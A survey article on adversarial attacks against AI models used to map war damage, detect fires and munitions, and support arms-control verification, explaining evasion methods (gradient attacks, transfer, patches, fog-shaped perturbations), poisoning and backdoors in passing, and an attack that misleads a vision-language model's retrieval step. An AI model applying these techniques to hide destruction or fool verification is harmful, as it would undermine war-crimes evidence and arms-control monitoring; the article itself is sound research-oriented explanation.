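# Adversarial attacks on AI used in conflict monitoring and arms-control verification

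## How AI is used to monitor wars and verify arms control

Conflict monitors, such as United Nations agencies, human rights groups, journalists and court investigators, gather and check evidence about wars they are not fighting in. Arms-control verification means checking whether states keep their agreements to limit weapons. Both rely on satellite images and video, and satellites and phones now produce far more of these than people can look through. Monitors have therefore begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) models to search the material for signs of interest, such as a collapsed roof or a banned bomb. An adversarial attack is an attempt to make such a model produce a wrong result. The parties being monitored often have the most reason to try this, and they may control the ground in the picture or supply the video themselves.

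*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a 2021 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, distinguishes what a state can observe on its own, chiefly by satellite, from what it can observe only with the other side's consent, through inspectors or installed cameras. Better satellites and AI widen what a state can observe alone, which should make some agreements easier to reach. But if violations become easier to hide, states need more intrusive inspection, which exposes more of their military secrets, and fewer agreements are worth signing. A reliable way of fooling monitoring models would make violations easier to hide. Nuclear inspectorates are also exploring AI for reviewing surveillance video, but war monitoring offers the clearest published examples of how such systems work and how often they err.

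### Maps of destroyed buildings

Analysts at UNOSAT, the United Nations satellite centre, map war damage by eye. They compare satellite images from before and after an attack and mark each damaged building with a point. The work is slow, and the sharp commercial images it needs are expensive. Researchers who want to automate this work use UNOSAT's points to train and test their models.

Mueller, Groeger and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring war destruction from space using machine learning*, built a classifier, a model that assigns an input to a category, to label squares of ground in six Syrian cities as "destroyed" or "not destroyed". Its input is a pair of images of the same square, about 32 metres on a side, one taken before the war and one taken later. The images have a ground sample distance (the width of ground that one pixel covers) of about 50 centimetres. The classifier outputs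 a score for how likely the square is to contain a destroyed building. A second model adjusts each score using the scores of neighbouring squares and of the same square on other dates, because destruction tends to cluster and people seldom rebuild during a war.

In *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones* (2024), Risso, Goffi and colleagues gave their models two half-metre-resolution images of Mariupol, from July 2021 and August 2022, and building outlines from the public map OpenStreetMap. The models assigned every pixel of a building to a damage category. The team graded the models' output against labels for 6,310 buildings. Civil engineers assigned 3,905 of these labels by inspecting the images, and the rest came from the UN's assessments.

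Repeatedly covering all of Ukraine with high-resolution images would cost more than most monitors can pay. *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine* (Dietrich, Peters and colleagues, 2024) instead uses free radar data from the European satellite Sentinel-1. Radar works at night and through cloud, but each pixel covers 10 metres. The model compares a year of readings from before the invasion with a later three-month period and gives each pixel a score from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of war damage. The software then averages these scores over each building's outline. By this measure, more than 400,000 buildings, about 2.7% of those large enough to assess, were probably damaged in the first two years of the war. The tool cannot confirm damage to any single building, and its developers propose using it to choose where analysts should look.

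Racek, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised detection of building destruction during war*, take a similar view of their own radar method, which needs no labelled examples. They tested it on Beirut, Mariupol and Gaza, and suggest using it, among other things, to decide where to buy high-resolution images, which cost roughly $25 to $50 per square kilometre. The models also keep changing. *Changes in Gaza* (2025) applies DINOv3, a newer general-purpose vision model, to grading damage there.

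### Fires in Sudan

Markets and villages have burned in the war that began in Sudan in April 2023, and outside observers can rarely reach them. *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Atwal, Pfoser and Rothbart, 2025) describes a model that looks for the burns in images from Planet Labs, a company whose satellites photograph most places almost daily at 3 metres per pixel. The model compares small image tiles of the same place from two dates by condensing each tile into a list of 128 numbers. A large difference between the two lists marks a possible fire or burn scar. The team trained the model on images of floods and other disasters elsewhere, so it needed no examples from Sudan.

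Atwal and colleagues put the delay at 24 to 30 hours after the satellite takes the image, including 18 to 20 hours waiting for the image to arrive. The satellite may take the image well after the fire, and the figure assumes a clear sky. They intend the system for verifying incidents that people have already reported, so there is usually a witness account or a news item to compare with the output. For the trial, at least three analysts reviewed each scene and agreed on where the burns were.

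### Video from Syria

The Syrian Archive has preserved footage of the Syrian war since 2014. According to Nesta, a British innovation foundation, software copies new videos from social media every day, citizens and journalists send in a smaller number directly, and staff verify times and places by hand. The archive worked with VFRAME, a project that builds open-source image-recognition tools for human rights research, to make the collection searchable.

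VFRAME's models are object detectors, which take a video frame and draw boxes around suspected munitions, each with a confidence score. Harvey, Evans and LaPlace report in *VFRAME* that in a 2022 pilot a detector found over 1,000 videos showing the RBK-250, a cluster bomb, among more than 3 million videos containing about 10 billion frames. They give no error rate. Specialists still have to watch what this kind of detector picks out, according to Nesta, which reported on a related experiment with British-made cluster munitions in footage of airstrikes. Nesta added that the precision of that detector was still unclear.

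Using a model to choose which items people will examine is called triage. An archive of this size would be unusable without it, but it also means that people may never open most of the files.

### From event to finding

Evidence in all of these systems passes through the same chain, and an adversary could interfere at any point in it.

| Stage | What happens | How an adversary could interfere |
|---|---|---|
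| Scene | A building burns or a bomb lands | Cover or alter objects, build decoys, stage an event |
| Sensor | A satellite or a phone records it | Block or jam the sensor, or act while it is not recording |
| Transmission | The recording travels to a server | Stop, delay or change it on the way |
| Archive | An organisation stores it | Submit fakes, delete originals, falsify dates and places |
| Model | Software scores and ranks it | Alter the model's inputs (evasion) or its training data (poisoning) |
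| Human review | Analysts examine what the model flags | Swamp them with false alarms |
| Finding | A monitor, inspectorate or court draws a conclusion | Dismiss genuine evidence as fake |

Few adversaries can reach every stage. An army that holds a town can change what a satellite photographs there, but it would have to break into a company's systems to change the image file. A video archive that collects from social media is more exposed, since anyone with an account can post a file that the archive's software may copy. The Syrian Archive also uses the tags that researchers add to videos to train its model, which links two of the stages.

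Many of the attacks in the table predate AI. For example, a tarpaulin over a crater hides it from both analysts and models. Attacks specific to AI mislead the model, but a person looking at the same image would still see what is there. Human reviewers can therefore catch these attacks if the image reaches them.

A model's output also needs support from other evidence before it counts as a finding. In March 2026 the Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale reported that the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's war, had razed 41 farming communities near El-Fasher between March and June 2024. Just Security's *Report Offers New Evidence of Starvation Crimes in Darfur* (2026) explains that the analysts combined heat readings from NASA satellites with sharper images, local news and social media. Farmland within 2 kilometres of the attacked villages accounted for 1.7% of the area's heat detections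 in 2019–2023 and 35% in 2024. Wild vegetation then spread inside 40 of the 41 villages, a sign that people and livestock had gone. Fooling one model would not undo a finding supported by that many kinds of evidence. The two lawyers who wrote the analysis, both of whom had advised the lab, judged the evidence strong on several war crimes but not enough by itself to establish genocidal intent.

### Error without an attacker

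All of these models make mistakes when nobody is trying to mislead them. A false positive reports something that is not there, and a false negative misses something that is. Precision is the share of a model's detections that are correct. Recall is the share of real cases that the model finds. The F1 score combines them. With TP for correct detections, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives,

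F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The F1 score reaches 1, or 100%, only when a model raises no false alarms and misses no cases. It leaves out the cases that a model correctly passes over, because counting them can make a poor model look accurate. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that labels every image "no damage". On a dataset where three quarters of the samples show no damage, it would be 75% accurate, but its F1 score for damage would be zero because it would never find a damaged building.

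*Computer Vision Detection of Explosive Ordnance* (Harvey and LeBrun, 2023) reports a test of VFRAME's detector for the 9N235, a bomblet that rockets have scattered widely in Ukraine. Out of 2,099 examples, the detector found 2,076 and missed 23. It also raised 63 false alarms, which gives an F1 score of 4,152 / 4,238, or 0.98. That is close to perfect, but only 44 of the examples came from social media, the kind of material that fills war archives. The others showed replicas, real munitions without their explosive, or both. Harvey and LeBrun caution that the score depends entirely on a test set that outsiders cannot inspect.

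The damage maps score much lower. In Mariupol, the best F1 score that Risso and colleagues obtained was 69% when the model only had to separate damaged from undamaged buildings, and 59% with three grades of damage. In the two-class task, the model scored 86% on damaged buildings but only 57% on undamaged ones. Training on local examples raised the three-grade score to 59% from the 38% the model reached when trained only on natural disasters. In the Sudan trial, F1 ranged from 62% to 81% across five sites. Old burn scars and dark debris caused most of the false alarms, and most of the missed fires were too small for 3-metre pixels. All five sites had confirmed fires and cloudless images, so performance on an ordinary day could well be lower.

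Detection results depend heavily on the confidence threshold, the score above which an output counts as a detection. When Dietrich and colleagues set theirs at 0.5, precision was 67% and recall 85%. At 0.655, with the same model and radar data, precision rose to 90% and recall fell to 47%. They preferred the stricter setting for their national map because the lower one would have produced too many false alarms to manage. Harvey and LeBrun suggest working through a very large video collection in steps, starting with matches that score above 90% and moving on to weaker ones when time permits. The threshold also makes an attacker's task easier, since hiding a ruined building only requires pushing its score just below the threshold rather than close to zero.

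When destruction is rare, a larger share of a classifier's alarms are false. Even in Aleppo, UNOSAT's analysts had marked a destroyed building in only 2.8% of the image squares by September 2016. Mueller and colleagues give an example with 100,000 images, of which 1,000 show destruction. A classifier that catches 90% of the destroyed cases and wrongly flags 15% of the intact ones will produce 900 correct detections and 14,850 false ones, so more than 94% of its alarms are wrong. On equal numbers of destroyed and intact images, 86% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. Their real model's average precision, which summarizes precision across all thresholds, was similarly much lower on the true proportions (0.24) than on a balanced sample (0.86). The second model raised average precision on the true proportions to 0.43.

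*Monitoring War Destruction from Space* (Mueller, Hersh and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, gave results by city. With destroyed and intact squares in their true proportions, average precision was 0.56 in Homs, where about 8% of the labelled squares were destroyed, and 0.12 in Daraa, where about 1% were. The team concluded that the method should be used alongside human verification, especially where destruction is slight. They also noted that nobody had checked UNOSAT's labels on the ground, so a model can reproduce the analysts' mistakes and still score well. Rare targets also lower precision in video searches. If one video in 3,000 shows an RBK-250 and a detector wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others, false alarms will outnumber real finds by about three to one.

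Racek and colleagues argue that comparing the systems by these scores is close to meaningless, because each team picks its own sample of undamaged buildings. Thresholds also transfer poorly between cities. On buildings in Mariupol, their method scored 0.56 with the threshold that had worked best in Beirut and 0.65 with one fitted to Mariupol.

A model's error rate under attack is hard to interpret without its error rate on the same images before the attack, because ordinary error rates differ greatly between systems. At the stricter Ukrainian threshold, the radar model already misses more than half of the damaged locations, so one more miss caused by an attack would not stand out. The 9N235 detector missed only 23 of 2,099 objects, so an attack that hid even a tenth of them would multiply its misses about ninefold.

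### False exhibits and suppressed events

An attacker can try to cause false positives or false negatives, which do different kinds of harm. A decoy or doctored video that the model flags as real can become false evidence. A human reviewer can compare it with other images of the place and ask where it came from, but this takes time. If there are many such items, monitors may raise the detection threshold to keep the number of alarms manageable, and the model will then miss more real events.

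A suppressed event is a real event that the model misses. If people see only what the model selects, they have nothing to examine and no sign that anything is missing. How completely an event is suppressed depends on what else could prompt a second look. The Sudan system starts from reported incidents, so when it misses one, there is still a witness account that doesn't match the output. A destroyed building usually stays destroyed, so the next satellite image offers another chance to find it. When the model misses a single video among 3 million, there is no such second chance unless someone filmed the same strike from another angle or a researcher comes across the file by its date and place.

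Monitors could look for suppressed events by having people check a random sample of the material the model didn't flag, but when events are rare, people would have to check a lot of material to find one. Suppose the RBK-250 detector had missed as many videos as it found, about 1,000 in 3 million. A reviewer would have to watch about 3,000 unflagged videos in full, on average, to find one that it missed.

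## How small changes to an input mislead a model: the theory

A computer stores an image as numbers, one or more for each pixel. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong, and the perturbation is the change. A perturbation is often too small for a person to see, but it can still reverse the output because the model adds up thousands of numbers and the attacker can shift each one in the direction that most increases the model's error.

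### A worked example

A simple hypothetical classifier judges whether a square of ground contains a destroyed building. Its input is a grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, or 10,000 brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The classifier multiplies each value by a fixed weight, either +0.05 or −0.05, and adds up the results. A total above zero means "destroyed". One image of a ruined house scores +2, which a standard formula converts to an 88% probability that the building is destroyed.

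To hide the ruin, an attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, and together they lower it by

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5

The score falls to −3 and the probability to 5%. A shift of 0.01 is less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so few people would notice it.

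Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. About half of the random changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel, typically leaving a net change of 0.0005 × √10,000 = 0.05, a hundredth of the attack's effect. A model that performs well on grainy images may therefore still fail under attack.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalize the argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a model has n inputs with weights of average size m, shifting each input by ε can move the score by εmn, so the more pixels an image has, the smaller the shift needs to be. They tried the attack on a similar classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Those images have only 784 pixels, and the shift of 0.25 per pixel was easy to see, although people could still read the digits.

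The smallest shift that brings the score to zero is the score divided by the combined size of all the weights. Here that is 2 / 500 = 0.004, or about one brightness level. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses twice that shift, which would turn the score of 2 into −2. With the Ukrainian radar map's stricter threshold of 0.655, a shift of 0.0027 would be enough to bring the score down to the threshold.

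### Searching for the perturbation

Most image models are neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of weighted sums with simple non-linear steps in between. The harmful direction then differs from image to image, and the attacker has to calculate it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

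maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation and θ the model's parameters, which include its weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, usually those below some size.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three common ways to measure the size of a perturbation. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L0 distance is the number of changed pixels. In the worked example, these are 0.01, 1 and 10,000, so the same perturbation is tiny by L∞ distance and as large as possible by L0 distance. None of the three matches human perception exactly.

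The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient, ∇ₓL, measures how quickly the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the sign of each value, so every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This is exactly the attack described above when the model is the simple classifier, but it is an approximation for a neural network because the gradient changes as the image does.

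Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, of size α, and recalculates the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Π stands for moving the image back inside the permitted limit whenever a step takes it outside. The multi-step method needs more computing than the one-step method but usually finds a more damaging perturbation. To check whether it was missing much more damaging ones, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. For each image, the final losses were close together. They conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better.

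Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and looked for the smallest change that makes the model choose a particular wrong class:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

The function f is zero or negative only when the model assigns the class the attacker wants, and c sets the balance between achieving that and keeping the change small. The setting κ controls how far the wrong class's score must exceed the others. This attack searches for the smallest change that misleads the model, whereas projected gradient descent looks for the change that causes the most error within a fixed size limit.

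Test results depend heavily on which attack the testers choose. A training method called defensive distillation cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's later attack succeeded against it on every image they tried. So a model that resists the one-step method may still have no real protection.

### What the attacker has to know

An attacker needs white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's inner workings, to calculate these gradients directly. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. *Evasion Attacks* (Farrell, 2023), a brief from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, adds "grey-box" access for attackers who know some of the training data, parameters or design.

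A black-box attacker can submit many slightly different inputs and watch how the output changes. This is much easier when the model returns exact scores rather than only labels. Withholding the scores would therefore hinder an attacker, but Kegelmeyer (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, also from Sandia, notes that users then can't tell a confident result from a doubtful one. Monitors would find that hard to accept, since they use the scores to decide what to look at first.

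A party under observation can seldom query a monitor's model. It may learn from a published map, months later, whether the model or an analyst marked a certain building, but that is very little information for finding changes that mislead the model. Commercial services are more exposed. F-Secure's *Threat modelling geospatial machine learning systems* examines a model that counts cars in satellite images and answers requests over an API, an interface for other programs. Any customer of such a service can send it test images.

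Attackers without access to a model can also rely on transfer, where an attack designed against one model works on another. They train a stand-in on similar data, design a white-box attack against it and use the result on the real target. An attacker targeting a damage classifier could train the stand-in on the same UNOSAT labels that researchers use. Goodfellow and colleagues tested two quite different digit classifiers on adversarial examples made for one of them. When both classifiers were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

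Transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box ones. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks classified 46% of small photographs correctly under their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% under black-box attacks. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that perturbations with a larger κ transfer better. Such perturbations generally have to be larger, so an attacker who doesn't know the model runs a greater risk of detection.

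Some monitoring tools, such as VFRAME and the Ukrainian radar tool, are open source. This lets other researchers check them, but it also shows attackers how they work. If the trained weights are public too, an attacker has white-box access.

### Patterns for many images and for real objects

The formulas assume that the attacker already has the image. An army that wants to hide something from a satellite has to act before the satellite takes the picture, so it would need a universal perturbation, a single pattern that misleads the model on many different images. Attackers look for one by maximising the average loss over a large sample of images. On the simple classifier, every successful pattern is close to universal because the harmful direction depends only on the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues found that in neural networks, too, the direction of a perturbation matters more than the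 exact input it is added to.

A pattern on a real object also has to survive sunlight, shadow, haze, the viewing angle and the blur of the sensor. The usual approach is to simulate many such conditions and choose the pattern that works best on average:

maximise the average of L(θ, v(x + δ), y) over many viewing conditions v

Here x + δ is the scene with the pattern added, and v turns it into the image that a sensor would record under one set of conditions. The pattern will work less well under any one set of conditions than a pattern made for those conditions alone. It may also fail outdoors if the simulation leaves out something important.

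An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to one area, designed to mislead a model. The attacker changes a few pixels a lot instead of changing all of them slightly. On the simple classifier, a patch of 10 by 10 pixels that shifts each pixel by 0.5 lowers the score by 100 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5, enough to take the ruined house from +2 to −0.5. With a ground sample distance of 50 centimetres, that patch would be 5 metres on a side. In the 3-metre images that Atwal and colleagues used in Sudan, it would be 30 metres on a side, and any detail in the pattern finer than 3 metres would blur away. An analyst could see the patch but might not know what it was for.

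### Why models are vulnerable

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, acknowledge that no explanation of adversarial examples has won wide acceptance. The disagreement matters in practice because each explanation implies a different defense, with different drawbacks.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to near-linearity. Engineers build networks that behave much like the simple weighted sum because such networks are easier to train, so they share its weakness. Near-linearity would explain why a one-step attack works so well. It would also explain why attacks transfer between models, since models trained for the same task learn similar weights. If so, a less linear model would solve the problem. The team tried radial basis function networks, which respond strongly only to inputs close to a learned pattern. These still misclassified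 55.4% of the attacked digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%, which would have warned a user. But they generalise poorly to new inputs, and more elaborate versions proved hard to train.

Later measurements conflict. Carlini and Wagner found that the score of the wrong class rises almost linearly as an image changes into its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more non-linearity along the path of the fast gradient sign method than in random directions, and concluded that this refutes the linear explanation. Both results could hold if many small bends add up to a fairly straight line. Even then, the network would not be linear in the strict sense that the original explanation assumed.

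Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that models learn patterns that predict the correct label but that people don't perceive. They call a pattern "non-robust" if a small perturbation can reverse its link to the label. In one experiment, they altered small photographs until a standard model put each in a different class, then relabelled each photograph with that class. For example, a dog that the model now classified as a cat was labelled "cat". The labels looked wrong to people, but a new model trained only on these pictures did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the new classes.

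Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training pictures so that they held mainly the patterns used by an attack-resistant model. Ordinary training on these pictures then produced a model that was fairly resistant itself. If this explanation is right, stopping models from using non-robust patterns makes them more resistant, but they lose the information in those patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that removing the patterns also lowered accuracy on natural images. A damage map made by a model trained this way might miss more real damage even when nobody is attacking it, and the accuracy of such maps is already limited. Ilyas and colleagues accept that non-robust patterns are not the only cause of adversarial examples, since another researcher has built some that don't use them.

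A third explanation is geometric. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies an artificial dataset with many dimensions. It proves that if a model has even a small error rate on this dataset, typical correctly classified points must lie close to misclassified ones. The only remedy would be to reduce the error rate. The proof applies only to the artificial data, but if something similar holds for satellite images, damage classifiers would be easy to fool because they already make many errors.

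Gorton and Lewis favour superposition as the explanation. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can combine many of these small effects, much as in the worked example. In small artificial networks, more superposition made attacks more damaging, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In a real image model, they could test only whether training against attacks reduced superposition, and they had to use an indirect measure. If they are right, a resistant model needs more capacity to do the same job. Mądry and colleagues had already found that resisting strong attacks takes a much larger network than classifying ordinary images.

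None of these accounts offers monitors a cure without trade-offs. Keeping a model secret may not protect it much, because attacks built on one model can work on another. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, found that models trained on similar data develop similar patterns of interference, which would let attacks transfer in this way. The linear and non-robust-feature accounts also predict transfer. Certified robustness, a proof that no perturbation below a given size can change a model's output, doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

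### Four threats to satellite image analysis

Evasion is only one way to interfere with a model. *The emerging AI battlespace* (Jingjie He, 2026), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, lists four threats to AI analysis of satellite images. These threats require different kinds of access.

| Threat | What the attacker does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Alters training data so that the model learns to make errors | The training images or labels, or a public source from which developers collect them |
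| Model evasion | Alters an input so that a finished model gets it wrong | The scene or the image file, and ideally knowledge of the model or a similar one |
| Data inference | Recovers information about the training data | A copy of the model, or the ability to query it |
| Model extraction | Builds a working copy of the model from its answers | Repeated queries and the outputs they produce |

Poisoning happens before or during training, so it may need months of preparation. It includes backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Extraction can make evasion easier, since an attacker with a good copy of the model can calculate gradients on it.

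Data inference attacks expose confidential information in a model's training data rather than cause errors. Kegelmeyer describes an attack that reconstructs a person's face by repeatedly querying a face-recognition model that can identify the person by name. By analogy, a model trained on confidential images of a nuclear plant could reveal details of the plant, so a state might refuse to let inspectors train on such images.

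Camouflage designed to mislead models could in theory produce enough decoys to overwhelm a monitoring system, especially one that tracks moving objects, according to He. But she adds that using such camouflage against satellites still needs thorough investigation.

### Who could edit the pixels?

Kegelmeyer calls most of the early research on evasion unrealistic because it assumed the attacker knew everything about the model and could change any pixel, as long as people wouldn't notice. He contrasts it with a study of an attack that added fake lung cancers to hospital scans. The study specified how an attacker would get access to the images, by planting malicious software in the hospital's systems.

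The party with the most to hide from a satellite can usually change only what is on the ground, not the image file. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, report that China's army teaches its troops to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them. The troops can't choose the exact angle or light, or check the result before the monitor receives it, so success rates from tests with edited image files probably overstate what they could achieve.

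A satellite operator or one of its employees could edit every pixel of an image, though a commercial operator would risk its reputation by doing so. A state that offers its own satellite images as evidence against a rival has the means and a motive, but it would be more likely to forge something people can see than to make changes too small to notice. The Federation of American Scientists warned in *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) that a new Google feature makes such visible forgeries much easier. Monitors reduce the risk of tampering when they get images directly from the operator rather than from third parties.

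Anyone who uploads a video controls its pixels completely, although a platform may compress the file and destroy a faint perturbation. But people who want a strike to go unnoticed rarely post footage of it. Witnesses post it, and soldiers who filmed their own attack can keep the video to themselves. The uploader's control is more useful for causing false positives, for example by flooding an archive with harmless clips altered so that a munitions detector flags them. To hide a witness's video, an attacker would have to get into the platform or the archive, where deleting the file might be easier than perturbing it.

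An intruder who can edit a satellite image has a similar choice between removing a ruined building and adding a faint perturbation. Removing the building would deceive people as well as the model, but an analyst could expose the edit by comparing the image with one from another satellite. A perturbation leaves nothing obvious to find in that comparison, but the ruin stays visible, so the attack works only if triage keeps people from opening the image.

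## Laboratory tests on satellite and aerial images

Most tests of attacks on overhead imagery take place entirely on a computer. Researchers run a model on labeled images and on edited copies of them. Only the edits differ, so the drop in performance measures how fragile the model is to them. To attack a real system this way, someone would have to alter the file before the model receives it, which few parties to a war can do. Most of the tests also use ordinary scenes such as airports, farmland and housing.

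### Several views of the same place

In *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2018), Czaja, Fendley and colleagues presented what they believed was the first study of adversarial examples in visible-light satellite images. They asked whether a single pattern could keep misleading a classifier each time a satellite passed over. They chose 66 scenes, each with at least eight clear views, from Functional Map of the World, a public collection of more than a million images labelled by land use. They had white-box access to the classifier, which had labelled every chosen image correctly.

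The team digitally pasted an opaque coloured square into the centre of each view, scaled to cover the same width of ground in every view, between 30 and 50 metres. The square was meant to make the classifier label the scene as a crop field, a hospital, an office building or a park. When the team designed the square using only one view of a place, the attack success rate (the share of attacked images that the model mislabels as the attacker wants) was 12% for the smallest square and 19% for the largest. Using four views raised these rates to 31% and 53%. Small differences between views could still defeat the attack. One square made the classifier label a helipad as an office building in one image but had no effect in another that looked almost the same.

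These rates cover the whole sequence of images, including the views used to design the square, so the rates on new images were probably lower. The classifier gave a wrong label of any kind to 67% of the images with the largest square designed on four views. Some of those errors may have occurred because the square covered the middle of the scene. The team reported no comparison with a plain square of the same size, which would have tested for this.

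Repeated images give a monitor some protection. If the largest square had an independent 67% chance of causing an error in each new image, it would fool the classifier four times in a row only about 21% of the time (0.673⁴). The real figure would be higher because images of one place resemble each other, but the attacker would still have to succeed on every pass.

### Attacks designed on a different model

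Monitors rarely give outsiders white-box access, so Xu and Ghamisi, in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2022), designed perturbations on a stand-in network and tested them on others. Standard attacks push the stand-in's final output towards a wrong answer, but they often work poorly on other networks. Xu and Ghamisi instead targeted an early layer, where different networks tend to respond to an image in similar ways. They blended ten images of different kinds of scene, then altered each target image so that the early layer responded to it much as it did to the blend. In one test, this misled a network of a different design on 71% of images, compared with 32% for a standard multi-step attack.

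Xu and Ghamisi released the altered images as a dataset called UAE-RS, so that other researchers can test their own models on them. The dataset covers scene classification, in which a model gives the whole image one label, and segmentation, in which it labels every pixel. The table leaves out the networks Xu and Ghamisi used to design the attacks.

| Source of the images | Task and measure | Networks tested | Original images | Altered images |
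|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM: 2,100 aerial images, 21 land uses | Classification, accuracy | 15 | 90–98% | 17–41% |
| AID: 10,000 Google Earth images, 30 scene types | Classification, accuracy | 15 | 88–96% | 6–23% |
| Vaihingen, Germany: aerial images | Segmentation, average F1 | 13 | 69–84% | 15–48% |
| Zurich: satellite images | Segmentation, average F1 | 13 | 66–83% | 32–67% |

Xu and Ghamisi give the size of the perturbation as 1 without stating the scale, but the altered images look much like the originals. The segmentation results come from only five test images per city. Networks that use a wide area around each pixel, such as ContextNet, generally lost less accuracy.

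These attacks were black-box in that Xu and Ghamisi used no knowledge of the target network. But the stand-in and the target were trained on the same images, which a real attacker might not have. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar models, notes that transfer may weaken when the two models' data differ. A monitor that trains its model on its own private labels may therefore be harder to attack than the table suggests.

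### Perturbations that look like fog

Compressing or smoothing an image can remove a faint perturbation. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes FogFool, an attack that puts the perturbation into artificial fog instead. The software first generates a soft, irregular fog pattern, then uses the model's gradients to thicken the fog in some places and thin it in others. It smooths the result after each step so that the fog still looks natural.

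The change to the image is large. The finished image is 60% fog layer and 40% original, and FogFool sets no limit on how much any one pixel may change. But most models kept more than 90% of their usual accuracy under unoptimised fog of the same strength, so the exact pattern of the fog causes most of the accuracy loss.

Zhuang and colleagues tested eight networks on UCM and on NWPU-RESISC45, a larger land-use dataset from which they removed the "cloud" class. With white-box access, FogFool changed the label of 97% of the UCM images that the networks had classified correctly, and almost 100% of the NWPU images. To test transfer, they designed the fog on three networks and tried it on the other five. It succeeded on 52% of UCM images and 84% of NWPU images, compared with 51% and 76% for the best competing attack. FogFool's narrow lead on UCM came mainly from AlexNet, a network from 2012, and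 the competing attack did better on three of the five.

The evidence that FogFool still works after image processing is also mixed. After a smoothing filter, it misled one network on 68% of UCM images, compared with 23% and 24% for two standard attacks. After JPEG compression, its success rate on another network was only 30%, compared with 28% for one of those attacks.

Zhuang and colleagues call the fog "physically plausible" only in the sense that it looks like real fog. Nobody can arrange real fog in the calculated pattern, so the attacker still has to edit the file. An analyst who found a town under fog would probably look for an image from another day. FogFool would be more useful against an automated system that labels hazy images without warning anyone that visibility was poor. If a system discards hazy images, the attacker doesn't need an optimised pattern, because any thick fog will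 keep the image out of the analysis.

### Systems that answer questions about images

A vision-language model produces a written answer to a question about an image. Some systems first search a library of written descriptions for those that best match the image, then give them to the model as reference material. If the search returns the wrong descriptions, the answer may be wrong even though it appears to be based on evidence.

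Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Clouds to Hallucinations*, attacked the search step with CloudWeb, a method that adds artificial cloud and haze to the image to make the search return text about weather instead of the scene. CloudWeb uses trial and error, varying features such as the thickness, softness and texture of the cloud and keeping the versions that bring the image closest to weather descriptions. The attacker needs a copy of the retriever, the model that matches images with text, but doesn't change the retriever or the library.

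The team used 700 images with questions, 100 from each of seven datasets. They measured how often at least one of the top five search results was about weather.

| Retriever | Original image | Random cloud added | CloudWeb designed on this retriever | CloudWeb designed on GeoRSCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoRSCLIP | 0.7% | 5.6% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| RemoteCLIP | 0.9% | 1.1% | 8.6% | 18.1% |
| OpenAI CLIP, smaller version | 0.9% | 4.3% | 12.9% | 23.3% |
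| OpenAI CLIP, larger version | 0.9% | 15.3% | 39.3% | 32.9% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.4% | 3.6% | 19.9% | 26.9% |

Transferred attacks were stronger than direct ones against three of the four other retrievers, although Han and colleagues write that transferring the attack weakens it. The most likely explanation is that the trial-and-error search stopped before it found the most effective clouds for those three. If so, the direct attack figures understate how vulnerable they are.

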